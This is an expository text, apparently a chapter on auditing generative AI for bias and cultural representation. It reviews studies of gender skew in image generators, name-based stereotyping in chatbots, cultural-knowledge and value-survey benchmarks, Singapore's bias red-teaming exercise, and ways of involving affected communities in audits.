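Gupta and Brown compared 8,000 images of 20 occupations from four successive versions of Stable Diffusion. Men appeared in 76.4% of the images, although the share of women in these jobs in the US averages about 50%. Even in ten jobs traditionally associated with women, 57.6% of the images showed men. Women make up about 82% of American social workers, but only 22% of those generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1.

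The study used both equal shares and the workforce as references. The third column of the table gives the average distance of each job's share of men from 50%. The last column gives the average shortfall of women compared with the workforce. Both are in percentage points.

| Version | Images of men | Distance from equal shares | Shortfall of women against workforce |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 28.9 | 27.1 |
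| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 31.5 | 27.6 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 81.0% | 32.5 | 31.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 29.1 | 20.4 |

The newest version is no better than the oldest when judged against equal shares, but it is clearly the best of the four when judged against the workforce. The two columns differ because the newest version draws women in most of the jobs that women mostly do. If its images of one of these jobs went from 60% men to 30% men, they would move further from equal shares but closer to the job's actual workforce. The study's title, *Newer Is Not Fairer*, therefore fits the comparison with equal shares better than the comparison with the workforce. The two references also conflict for construction workers, where between 97% and 100% of the images showed men, which is close to the 96% in the US workforce but far from half.

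Workforce figures can also be flawed benchmarks, because one official category may combine jobs with very different shares of women. Gupta and Brown compared images of "a scientist" with a broad category that is 48% women. It includes physicists, about 20% of whom are women, and psychologists, about 75% of whom are. In the images, 1% to 18% of scientists were women, depending on the version. Even the highest share is about 57 points too low if "a scientist" suggests a psychologist, but only about 2 points too low if it suggests a physicist.

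#### Newer image generators

These four versions are fairly old, and more recent models no longer all lean toward the same gender. *Beyond the Prompt* tested six open models on five hospital jobs, with 100 images for each combination of job and prompt wording. Qwen-Image drew mostly men, while FLUX.1-dev drew women in most roles. In January 2026, Balestri generated 3,200 images with two commercial products, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, using four nearly synonymous prompts such as "a person, photorealistic" and "someone, photorealistic". Gemini tended to draw women and GPT Image tended to draw men, so pooling their outputs would have made both look more balanced than they were. More than 96% of each product's images showed people who appeared white, a higher share than any plausible benchmark for the world's population.

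An auditor therefore can't assume that a finding about gender carries over from one image generator to another, or even from one version to the next. An auditor also can't rely on standard formulas alone to determine how people will judge the images. For *BAFIS*, Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) collected 21,140 images from five models and found that established bias measures agreed only partly with users' ratings.

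### Answers that change with the user's name

Chatbots can portray groups badly, and they can also stereotype their own users. Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI tested six of the company's models for the second problem. ChatGPT can remember a user's name, so the researchers took the first messages of real conversations and had the models answer each as if the user had a different name. Another model, GPT-4o, then judged whether a pair of answers reinforced a harmful stereotype, for example by advising Mary to become a nurse and John a doctor.

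Some such pairs arise by chance, because a chatbot may suggest nursing to anyone. The researchers therefore subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes, in which John gets the nursing advice. Reversed stereotypes were only about a tenth as common as the stereotypes themselves, so subtracting them is unlikely to have hidden many harmful answers.

For gender, the net rate was below 0.1% on a random sample of prompts for every model. It was higher on open-ended tasks. When users asked for a story, the rate exceeded 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model. For the other models, it stayed below 1% on every task. The final stage of training, which rewards preferred answers, reduced the bias to between a third and a twelfth of its earlier level in the models and tasks tested. The researchers found no significant difference in the quality of answers by gender or race.

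The results for race are less reliable. Eloundou and colleagues asked human raters to judge some of the same pairs and calculated the correlation between the human and automated ratings, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none. It was 0.86 for gender, 0.75 for comparisons of Asian and White names, 0.67 for Black and White names, and 0.34 for Hispanic and White names. They conclude that models from other companies would not have been substantially better judges, but in their data Meta's Llama 3.1 405B reached 0.69 on the Hispanic comparison. An auditor should compare the ratings of several automated judges with those of people from the groups concerned before choosing one.

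A name test also keeps the user's message the same, so it can't detect bias against the way people write. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) addressed this with matched guise probing, in which researchers give a model similar content in two dialects and compare what it associates with the speakers. The models they tested associated speakers of African American English with more negative traits and less prestigious jobs. The same models were much more positive when asked openly about Black people, so an audit that only asked direct questions would have missed the prejudice.

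OpenAI's 2026 safety report on the GPT-5.6 models describes a narrower form of the name test. It uses more than 600 difficult prompts in conversations where the user first gives a typically male or female name. GPT-4o, by then two years old, still did the grading. OpenAI chose prompts on which an earlier model, GPT-4o-mini, had shown a lot of bias, and divides the result by ten to estimate the rate in ordinary use. The test is useful for tracking old weaknesses, but a newer model may be biased on different prompts, and ten may not be the right divisor for it. The test also compares only male and female names, although the earlier study had found automated ratings weakest on race.

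### When treating groups alike is a mistake

In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced images of racially diverse Nazi soldiers. Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people and explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Showing a range makes sense for "a doctor", where the user leaves the person's appearance open. But the make-up of the German army of the 1940s is known, and the image generator should have used it as its reference. US federal rules on politically neutral AI later addressed the same complaint.

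Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that the episode reflects the wider mistake of treating every distinction between groups as unfair. Their other examples include Gemini suggesting Benedict Cumberbatch for the role of the last emperor of China, and Claude replying that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that a model could do well on 32 of them by ignoring group differences altogether.

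They therefore wrote eight tests of 2,000 questions each. In half of the questions the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. Two scores summarise the results:

Difference awareness = correct distinctions ÷ all questions that call for a distinction

Contextual awareness = correct distinctions ÷ (correct distinctions + distinctions drawn where the groups should be treated alike)

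Suppose a model correctly distinguishes between groups in 600 of the 1,000 questions where it should, and wrongly does so in 200 questions where it shouldn't. Its difference awareness is 600 ÷ 1,000, or 0.60. Its contextual awareness is 0.75, because it was right in 600 of the 800 questions where it distinguished between groups. Random guessing gives a third on each measure.

GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B scored at least 0.95 on two popular older benchmarks but rarely reached 0.75 on the new tests. Telling a model to avoid bias usually made it worse at recognizing differences between groups. Some models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation answered that there was no difference when given this instruction.

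#### Newer models

The problem has persisted. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran four of the eight tests on ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. They tried follow-up prompts meant to reduce bias and, separately, a two-step prompt in which the model decides whether group membership matters to the question before answering it. The table gives Luna's scores as percentages, with accuracy calculated over all 2,000 questions in a test.

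| Test | Difference awareness, plain question | After follow-up prompts (average) | With two-step prompt | Accuracy, plain question | Accuracy, two-step prompt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful assumptions | 17.2 | 0.8 | 41.9 | 57.1 | 68.9 |
| Offensive phrases | 27.1 | 12.0 | 43.6 | 59.5 | 68.9 |
| Affirmative action | 76.8 | 24.8 | 89.7 | 60.4 | 51.9 |
| Cultural appropriation | 39.8 | 11.6 | 55.8 | 67.9 | 60.5 |

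All three follow-up prompts lowered Luna's difference awareness on every test. One of them only repeated the question, so part of the drop may come from the repetition rather than from any instruction about bias. The two-step prompt raised difference awareness on every test but reduced accuracy on two of them. On the affirmative action test, Luna's first-step answers classified group membership as relevant in 96.7% of the questions, although it should have been relevant in only half.

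#### What an auditor can take from the dispute

Equal treatment is a useful test because an auditor can swap one group for another and check whether the output changes, without deciding which differences are legitimate. Wang and colleagues accept that distinguishing between groups in the wrong situation is unfair discrimination and can make differences between people look fixed. For decisions about individuals, such as whom to interview, equal treatment remains the safer starting point.

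Wang and colleagues' argument is strongest on matters of fact. The US military draft has applied to men and not to women, and a chatbot that denies this is wrong. Four of their eight tests are factual. The other four, which Zhang and colleagues used, depend on values. They include questions about whether Black Americans should get extra help to enter a profession, and who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party. A low score on these may mean that a model disagrees with the researchers, as many people would. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that users may hold other values, and they advise against averaging the tests. An auditor who uses them should report the factual results separately and state the value that each of the other tests assumes.

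### Why practitioners leave published measures unused

Auditors of generative systems can choose from many published datasets and formulas. Harvey and colleagues interviewed 12 people who evaluate systems built on language models, mostly at large technology companies and start-ups, and found that no more than one or two of them used any given published measure. Five of the 12 had been unable to use any.

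The most common complaints were that a measure did not capture what it was supposed to, or did not fit the product. One interviewee examined a dataset for testing gender bias in hate-speech detectors and found that many of the examples merely contained words about gender. Another said that every public benchmark the team used had some rows that made no sense. All 12 interviewees had rejected measures as too general. For example, a list of racial stereotypes collected for research may have little to do with what a workplace assistant is likely to write. Several interviewees had built their own tests instead.

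Half were also uneasy about public benchmarks because the questions may have been in a model's training data, which would make a good score weak evidence of how the model treats people. Others didn't know how to interpret a score. One asked, "when will this number become problematic?" Some put off measuring a harm if they had no idea how to fix it. That is understandable in a busy team, but it means that the harms that are hardest to fix get the least attention.

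Practical constraints could keep teams from using even a good measure. Customer contracts prevented some teams from sending data to outside tools, licences ruled out some datasets, and people lacked the time to search for what already existed. One company wanted about 30 test cases that must never fail, as in ordinary software testing, but had no obvious way to choose them from a benchmark of thousands of questions.

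The 12 practitioners interviewed are probably not typical. The researchers emailed 73 other practitioners without an introduction and got one interview, and people who had struggled with published measures may have been more willing to talk. All the interviews were in English. One interviewee, who speaks a less widely used European language, had considered building a measure for that language but gave up because so few people would adopt it.

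## Auditing how a system represents cultures

Researchers use the word "cultural" for tests of three separate things: knowledge of local facts and customs, agreement with a population's values, and depiction that members of a culture recognise as fitting. A system can do well on one and badly on the others. For example, a chatbot may correctly describe what Moroccans eat for breakfast and still give advice that most Moroccans would reject. An image generator may draw a Pakistani mosque correctly but show the people outside in 1970s clothes. Auditors therefore have to specify which of the three each criterion covers.

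### Knowledge of everyday life

An auditor can test knowledge by asking questions and marking the answers. Finding the right answers is harder, because people seldom write online about ordinary matters such as what small children eat as a snack. For *BLEnD*, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) therefore collected them by hand. Native speakers from 16 countries and regions wrote questions about food, sport, family, education, holidays and work, and the researchers kept 500. Five people from each place then answered them. Nearly all of these people had lived there for more than half their lives. A model's short answer counts as correct if it matches any answer they gave. A multiple-choice version mixes the local answer with answers from other countries.

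The 16 models in that study averaged 79% on English questions about the US and 12% on Amharic questions about Ethiopia. GPT-4, the best of them, scored 32 percentage points higher on South Korea than on North Korea, although both sets of questions were in Korean.

In *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026) extended the benchmark to 33 language-culture pairs and ran a competition on it, in which 62 teams submitted final entries. The organisers report results on the new data separately because they suspect that some models had been trained on the old questions, which had been public since 2024. Two teams had perfect scores on the original Chinese set. The table gives percentage scores on the new data for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that the organisers ran with a simple prompt for comparison.

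| Country | Multiple choice, in English | Short answer, in English | Short answer, in a local language |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| France | 97.4 | 67.4 | 78.6 (French) |
| Japan | 89.0 | 54.0 | 66.4 (Japanese) |
| Ecuador | 99.2 | 61.2 | 53.2 (Spanish) |
| Ireland | 91.1 | 60.0 | 41.0 (Irish) |
| Morocco | 84.9 | 43.4 | 31.2 (Arabic) |
| Average of all new sets | 92.7 | 59.5 (both short-answer columns) | |

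The short-answer results are closer to real use than the multiple-choice results, because users don't give a chatbot four options with three from other countries. A company that published only the multiple-choice results could present its model as an expert on Ecuador. Auditors should also test in the languages the product's users write in, because GPT-4.1 did better in French and Japanese than in English, and worse in Irish and Moroccan Arabic.

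Newer technology made surprisingly little difference. The winning team in the short-answer contest gave GPT-5.2 documents about each region to consult, and its average was also 59.5%. Perhaps newer models know little more about daily life, but the marking probably lowers scores too. The software looks for matching words and can reject a correct answer in another form. When one team had people check its Persian answers, they rated the system 18 points higher than the software had. The answer key also relies on only five local people per question. In the original data, an average of 3.16 of the five agreed on the most popular answer, so a sixth person might well have added a new one.

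The benchmark also leaves out much of what makes a place distinctive. To give every country the same questions, Myung and colleagues removed those that applied to only one. For the 17 new sets, the teams translated or adapted the existing questions, so the Irish set contains Irish people's answers to questions chosen by people elsewhere. An auditor who uses such a benchmark should add questions from the community itself.

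### Agreement with a population's values

Researchers measure the values a model expresses by asking it questions from international opinion surveys and comparing its answers with people's. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023) introduced a dataset for this purpose, with questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center.

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, used ten survey questions on matters such as happiness, trust, God, abortion and respect for authority. An established statistical method condenses a country's average answers to these questions into two coordinates on a map. The horizontal coordinate runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and gender equality. The vertical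 one runs from traditional to secular values. The researchers asked five OpenAI models to answer as "an average human being", varied that phrase in ten ways for all but the oldest model, and placed the average result on the same map. They then measured the straight-line distance to each of 107 countries and territories:

d = √[(x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²]

GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. All five models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

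The researchers also told the models to answer as a person born and living in a particular country. As a result, GPT-4o's average distance fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and its distance from Jordan fell to 0.36. The instruction did not reduce the distance for 29% of countries and territories, and it increased the distance for some of them. The distance from Finland rose to 2.43, so GPT-4o's answers were less typical of Finland when it was told to answer as a Finn than as an average human being.

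A small distance can also be a coincidence. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models gave similar scores for all the countries it examined, near the middle of almost every scale. A model that answers 50 out of 100 for every country will match a country whose true score is 50, even if it has no information about that country. An auditor therefore also has to check whether the model's answers vary between countries as people's answers do.

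#### Results that change with the format

A more basic objection is that a model's answers may depend on how the questions are presented. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five leading models 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They changed only the presentation, by reversing the order of the options or by having the model reply with an option's text instead of its number. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

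Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison with 11 countries. GPT-4o again ranked some nationalities above others on a four-point scale, which forces a preference, but it chose "no preference" every time on a five-point scale with a neutral middle option.

That result doesn't show that GPT-4o is impartial, since a model may have learned to give a safe answer to a sensitive question. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work arguing that direct questions about values can trigger a model's safety training and hide its preferences, and it probes models with scenarios instead. But indirect tests can be unstable. Khan and colleagues also had models choose between job application letters written in culturally different tones, such as individualist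 and collectivist. Asking the models for reasons before the rating significantly changed their preferences on three of the six cultural dimensions.

They also doubt that a prompt can make a model answer like people from a given country. Even with an optimised prompt, the models' answers were on average 1.94 times as far from people's answers as countries' answers were from each other. With a simpler prompt, they were 6.14 times as far. The success that Tao and colleagues had with Jordan can be consistent with this, because a model can land near a country on a two-dimensional map while getting many individual questions wrong. Part of the gap may come from the comparison itself, since a country's figure averages many people's answers and so tends to be moderate, while a model picks one option.

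#### What survives the objection

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the map exercise with 12 models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. For each model and question they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio, in which every spread is a standard deviation:

ratio = (spread across repeated runs + spread across wordings) ÷ spread between models

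A value above 1 means the noise is larger than the differences between models the test is supposed to detect. This happened in 49 of 117 cases (42%). Changing only the tone of the instructions, such as from neutral to friendly, moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, more than half the distance between GPT-4o and Jordan in the earlier study.

The 42% depends partly on how the formula combines the two kinds of noise. If the spread is 0.3 across runs, 0.9 across wordings and 1.0 between models, adding the first two gives a ratio of 1.2, which fails. If the two kinds of noise are independent, the usual formula is √(0.3² + 0.9²), which gives a ratio of 0.95 and passes. The ratio also rises when the models resemble each other. If all 12 gave nearly the same Scandinavian answer, the spread between models would be close to zero and the test would fail, even though the results clearly showed where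 the models stood in relation to Jordan.

The ratio is therefore mainly a reason not to rank models against each other. The general lean toward self-expression is better supported, since all ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place fell in that half of the map. They could not place the other two because those models refused some questions. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, never answered those about homosexuality and abortion. Auditors should report refusals separately, because leaving them out makes a model look as if it had no position on the most disputed subjects.

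An auditor can reasonably use a value survey to show that a model's default answers lean towards one part of the world, as long as the result holds across several wordings, both orders of the options, and scales with and without a neutral choice. Khan and colleagues don't consider such surveys fundamentally invalid, but they recommend that researchers register their method in advance and invite others to try to disprove the result. Even a stable result describes only survey answers, which Tao and colleagues warn may not predict what a model does when asked to write an email or settle a family argument.

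### Depictions that people recognise

Surveys and quizzes can't show whether a picture of a festival looks right to the people who celebrate it. In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) call an evaluation "thick" if it records how members of a culture interpret an output, in their own terms and context. They borrow the term from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who distinguished thin from thick description. A thin description of a wink records that an eyelid closed, while a thick description records that it was a signal to a friend.

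The researchers, who work at Google, recruited 37 people through local partners: 11 in Sri Lanka, 11 in Pakistan and 15 in India. Each participant wrote prompts that combined an identity with a place or event, such as Punjabi women in front of a particular mosque in Lahore. A researcher generated the images, and the participants, working alone, commented on them. They then met in workshops of about four hours to discuss their judgements, refine prompts and debate what good representation would be. The researchers left "good" and "representation" undefined so that the participants would supply the meaning.

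From the comments and discussions, Qadri and colleagues drew five dimensions.

| Dimension | What people looked for | Example from the workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | A real object with the wrong form | Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower in the wrong shape |
| Missingness | The absence of things that give a place its identity | No beaches, post offices or railway stations in images of Sri Lanka |
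| Specificity | Details from a different culture or subculture | Long dresses and hijabs that looked more Arab than Pakistani |
| Coherence | Things that don't belong together, or behaviour that doesn't fit the setting | People boating at a Sikh temple |
| Connotation | What the image implies about the people in it | Beards on all the men in images of Pakistan |

An outsider can check an image of the Lotus Tower against a photograph. The boats are harder to check because the water, the boats and the temple may each look accurate. The beards are harder still because many Pakistani men have one. A participant objected to the pattern of beards because it matched a Western stereotype, and pointed to the men in the room, one of whom had no beard.

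Discussion also changed what people asked for. Some Pakistani participants wanted fewer women in traditional dress, so that the country would look modern. Others replied that most women in a bazaar do dress that way. One participant suggested that one image in four could show a woman from "a modern society". Another said that ambassadors would want a flattering picture, while the group wanted the stray cats and electricity poles left in. A five-point rating scale would have recorded that these people disagreed, but not why.

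Qadri and colleagues want thick evaluations to complement quantitative tests, which they consider suitable for matters such as the shape of a landmark. Their method is slow and hard to scale. Because the study didn't count mistakes, it also can't show how often a generator makes a given mistake or whether a new version makes fewer. An auditor could get both kinds of evidence by having a workshop identify the faults that matter and then having local reviewers count them in a few hundred new images.

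### Singapore's exercise in nine countries

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran a larger audit in late 2024. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes the procedure in enough detail for others to repeat it. In red teaming, testers try to make a system produce output it shouldn't. These testers looked for cultural stereotypes, and the organisers told them to write as ordinary users rather than as attackers.

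The 54 testers who came to Singapore were experts in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies, from China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. In workshops beforehand, each country's group had shared examples of local prejudice and chosen the three kinds of bias that worried them most. The testers then worked in English and in Mandarin, Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Malay, Korean, Thai or Vietnamese. Each country's testers received three of four models under code names: Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 70B, Cohere's Aya and AI Singapore's SEA-LION. In December, 308 people from seven countries continued the testing online, with Tamil added to the languages.

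When testers thought a reply was biased, they flagged it and gave a reason. Trained annotators then accepted or rejected the flag.

| Round | Flagged replies | Accepted as biased | Share accepted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| In person, English | 829 | 408 | 49.2% |
| In person, regional languages | 1,380 | 927 | 67.2% |
| Online, all languages | 3,104 | 1,887 | 60.8% |

Gender bias was the largest category in the in-person testing, with 26.1% of the accepted flags. Some of the best finds depended on local knowledge. A tester in the Singapore group asked for a dialogue between three prisoners convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name. The tester recognised three local stereotypes, which an outsider might have praised as a varied cast.

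#### What the numbers can support

The percentages are shares of the replies that testers flagged, so they don't show how often the models were biased. At one point, though, the report describes such a figure as a share of "all prompts". The testers were looking for bias and earned points for finding it, so even the number of flags is a poor guide to ordinary use. They also tried different prompts on each model, so the results can't be used to rank the models.

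IMDA takes the higher share in regional languages as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, though it accepts that the testers' language skills had some influence. Differences between the annotators may also have raised the share. Staff linked to IMDA judged the English replies, while an annotator from each country judged the replies in that country's language. If the national annotators were more alert to local prejudice, or more lenient towards their own teams, the share would have risen without any difference in the models. IMDA could have tested this by having the same bilingual people judge both sets.

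A single reply is also weak evidence of a stereotype. There are six ways to match three names with three crimes, so a model that matched them at random would produce the offensive version one time in six. IMDA describes a similar problem with prompts that force a choice, such as which of two communities is more likely to commit a crime. The model may pick whichever community is named first, and reversing the order would reveal this.

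The annotators had to label each reply as either harmful or not, though some would have preferred a sliding scale for borderline cases. In one such case, a man from the Indian state of Bihar wanted a partner, and the model suggested cities in Bihar. A tester called this narrow, but many people in India look for a partner from their own region.

### Countries, languages and the people within them

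All these studies organise their evidence largely by country, because surveys, recruiters and regulators do. Ousidhoum and colleagues acknowledge that this practical choice is narrower than what anthropologists mean by culture. Language is no better as a stand-in for culture, because a model's scores in one language can differ widely between countries. GPT-4.1's short answers in Tamil scored 65.2% for Singapore and 38.6% for Sri Lanka, and those in Arabic scored 64.6% for Egypt and 31.2% for Morocco.

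A national average also hides whose views a model reflects. *Implicit bias in digital health*, a study of public attitudes to health, found that language models matched the attitudes of internet users, richer people and better-educated people more closely than those of others. A model could move closer to a country's average while misrepresenting people in its villages. An auditor with access to the survey's individual answers should also compare the model with groups inside the country.

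In the workshops, a woman from Kashmir explained that adding women in hijabs may look like diversity elsewhere in India, but Muslims are the majority where she lives. For her, diversity would have meant Muslim women without hijabs and women of other religions. In Pakistan, one participant described ten days of celebrations for the festival of Nauroz in the northern town of Skardu, including egg-knocking contests. Another had never heard of anyone celebrating it in Lahore or Karachi. An auditor who asked only the second participant might have rejected a correct image of the festival.

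Majority votes remove variety within a culture. Suppose three of five local people say that families eat rice on a certain holiday and two say bread. In a multiple-choice test that accepts only the most popular answer, a model that always says rice gets full marks, even though it never gives the answer that two of the five people gave. The auditor can avoid this by asking the model the same open question many times and comparing the mix of its answers with the mix of local people's answers.

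Voting on what to test carries the same risk. None of the nine national groups in Singapore's exercise put sexual orientation or disability among its top three concerns, so neither had its own category in the tests. Yet the Indonesian participants had described prejudice in their country that links gay people with AIDS. A majority may leave out a group because of the same prejudice the audit should detect, so auditors need to include some topics regardless of the vote.

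### Local norms and equal treatment

Measuring agreement with a population's values is awkward when the population disapproves of some of its own members. One of the ten map questions is whether homosexuality is justifiable. If an auditor treats distance from a conservative country's average as a defect, a model can score better by giving less tolerant answers. Leaving every model with Scandinavian default values isn't neutral either. Tao and colleagues point out that people increasingly write with these tools, which may put views they don't hold into their emails.

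Auditors can resolve much of the conflict by separating describing a norm from endorsing it. In the Singapore exercise, a tester asked in Malay what happens if Malay women don't wear a headscarf. The model's answer was that older women without one are a negative influence on teenagers. An answer that some Malays believe this and others don't would have been more accurate and less insulting. Auditors should therefore judge descriptions of norms by their accuracy, including how accurately they represent disagreement within the culture.

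Advice is harder to audit. An Indonesian tester asked for a paragraph urging a friend's wife to give up her career, and the model wrote one that appealed to her duties as a Muslim woman. The tester flagged the reasoning as faulty even within that religious setting. Someone else might say the model had only helped a user express his opinion, and would have done the same for a user who wanted to encourage the wife to keep working. An auditor could test this by making the opposite request and checking whether the model helps as readily.

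Decisions about people leave the least room for local custom. A bank that screens job applicants can't excuse a low selection rate for women by citing a survey in which most people think men should have the jobs. The women who lose interviews belong to that culture too, and the survey average may not reflect their views.

### Whether fairness tests are themselves Western

Barcomb, Licorish and colleagues (2026), in *How Fair is Software Fairness Testing?*, argue that fairness tests promote Western values as universal standards. In their view, auditors use Western demographic categories, datasets and ideas of harm, and a system that passes can then spread around the world certified as fair. They object to treating the majority group's results as the standard and everyone else's as a deviation. They also describe conflicts that no formula can settle. For example, a test may require full transparency,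 while an Indigenous community regards some of its knowledge as its own and not for disclosure.

The paper argues a position and reports no experiments, but the Singapore exercise supports its point about categories. The organisers started from BBQ, a benchmark that covers nine kinds of bias relevant to English speakers in the US, not including caste or home region. The Indian group made caste a priority, and five of the nine groups put geography in their top three. An auditor who used the American list unchanged would have missed both caste and geography.

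There is less support for the stronger claim that equal treatment is a Western ideal. Testers from nine Asian countries objected to unequal treatment, such as when models steered women towards housework or named an Indian state as the likely home of a neighbour whose cooking smells. The testers were experts whom the organisers had asked to look for bias, so their objections don't prove that everyone in those countries would agree, but they make it hard to dismiss equal treatment as a foreign idea. Auditors can still adapt the groups, examples and threshold to the place.

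Barcomb and colleagues also want communities to be able to refuse a system altogether. In a fairness test, auditors normally assume that the system will be used and check only whether it treats people evenly. If a community doesn't want its sacred designs in an image generator, drawing them more accurately makes things worse. An auditor should be able to record that objection as a finding.

### Criteria for a cultural audit

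The following criteria cover the three kinds of test and the conflicts between them. Some criteria produce a number that another auditor could reproduce. Others depend on the judgement of people who know the culture, and those people must decide what to count before a number is useful.

| Criterion | How to test it | Score or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday knowledge | Ask open questions that local people wrote, in the languages users write in, and compare accuracy between communities | Score, after local people have checked the answers marked wrong |
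| Correct objects | Compare landmarks, dress and food with reference photographs | Score |
| Stable values | Repeat survey questions with different wordings, option orders and scales, and count refusals | Score |
| Acceptable values | Ask the people concerned which disagreements matter for this product | Judgement |
| Missing, unspecific or incoherent details | Let a workshop list the faults, then have local reviewers count them in a larger sample | Judgement, then score |
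| Connotation | Hold a discussion and record the reasons on each side | Judgement |
| Stereotypes in ordinary use | Run fixed prompts many times and report the biased share of all replies | Judgement of each reply, then score |
| Variety within the culture | Compare the mix of regions, religions and generations with a stated reference | Score, after local people have chosen the groups |
| Equal treatment | Run paired tests on advice and decisions, using groups that matter locally, such as castes | Score |
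| Refusal | Ask whether the community wants the system to depict or use the material at all | Judgement |

The criteria that need judgement require a rule for failure too. For an image generator that a Pakistani tourist office plans to use, the rule might read as follows, with invented numbers:

> Residents of six regions write the prompts, and the office generates 300 images. The generator fails if two of three local reviewers find an incorrect building, garment or object in more than 5% of them. A panel of 18 residents, three from each region, then discusses 40 randomly chosen images. After the discussion, the generator also fails if at least six members, or all three from any one region, consider a recurring portrayal demeaning. The audit report must give the reasons of members who found the portrayal demeaning and of those who did not.

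The clause about a single region is there because 15 people from elsewhere could otherwise outvote the three whom the images insult.

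## Involving the people affected

A panel like the tourist office's gives residents a say after the images are made, but people affected by a system can also contribute earlier and later in an audit. The table uses the example of the bank that screens job applicants with software to show how consulting applicants differs from giving them power over the outcome.

| Step | What applicants could contribute | Consultation | Power |
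|---|---|---|---|
| Naming harms | A harm the bank overlooked, such as low scores for career breaks | The bank notes the suggestion | The auditor must test for it |
| Setting criteria | A view on which definition of fairness to use | The bank asks for preferences | The criterion needs their agreement |
| Testing | Realistic applications | They report odd results | They choose some of the tests |
| Interpreting results | The reasons a gap matters to them | They comment on a draft | The report prints their dissent in their own words |
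| Deciding on deployment | A case for not using the software | The bank listens | They can block it, or send the decision to someone independent |

Arnstein's ladder, a scale of participation from the era of American urban renewal, places token consultation well below delegated power. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) applied the same idea to 131 AI projects and found that people participated most often in defining the problem, evaluation and governance, and less often in building or training the model. The collection includes only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions, so it can't show how common mere consultation is. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) cites a survey of more than 80 papers in which most projects used communities as informants and left the decisions to others.

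Setting criteria is probably the hardest step to share. Most people can explain why a decision seems unfair, but few can turn that explanation into a formula and a threshold. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) warns that experts who do this for them may misread what they meant. An auditor can reduce that risk by showing participants a few invented cases and the draft criterion's verdict on each, then asking whether they agree.

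### Recruitment, pay, training and protection

Auditors should first recruit the people who bear the consequences of the system. *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harm, separates active stakeholders, who shape a system, from passive ones, who are only affected by it. For hiring software, developers and recruiters are active and applicants are passive. A bank that interviewed only its recruiters could truthfully report that it had consulted stakeholders, even if it had not spoken to anyone the software rejected.

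Payment for participants varies. Teachers in a study in Hawai'i each received a $40 gift card for a one-hour workshop. Amsterdam gives members of its advisory council of welfare clients an expense allowance, capped at a level set in tax law. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) also requires the city to explain policy questions to members, help them learn about relevant subjects and write up their advice as they want it. This help may matter more than the allowance, since few people can assess a risk model in their spare time. The PHAWM project builds tools that people without AI expertise can use in audits generally, according to *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026).

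Participants also take risks, since they may reveal their sexual orientation or that they receive benefits, and they may have to read offensive material. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) identifies a further burden in audits of generative systems, where people often have to invent harmful content instead of reviewing it. An auditor can offer reviewing tasks, let people stop without losing their pay, and store names apart from comments. Participants should also know beforehand who will own the material they contribute.

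### Non-experts as auditors of public services

Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Detection*, tested whether people can audit government AI from a plain description. They recruited through Prolific, a website that connects researchers with paid participants, and removed anyone who failed either of two questions about a three-minute video on AI bias. The paper reports a sample of 110 people, but gives demographics for 130 and bases one of its main models on 107. Participants first followed a worked example in which a fictional social worker audits a hiring system. Each then assessed up to three of 13 systems, such as one that allocates housing support. They answered questions about what each system overlooked, how risky a mistake would be, whom it might harm and which group the system's designers should focus on.

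In 81.5% of responses, participants named at least one group that the researchers had listed as at risk. On average, they named 51.6% of the listed groups. They usually named race and national origin when these were relevant, but named age only 43% of the time and parental status 29%. These figures depend on the researchers' lists. For software that evaluates teaching materials, the list contained only parental status, so a participant who named disability instead would have scored zero.

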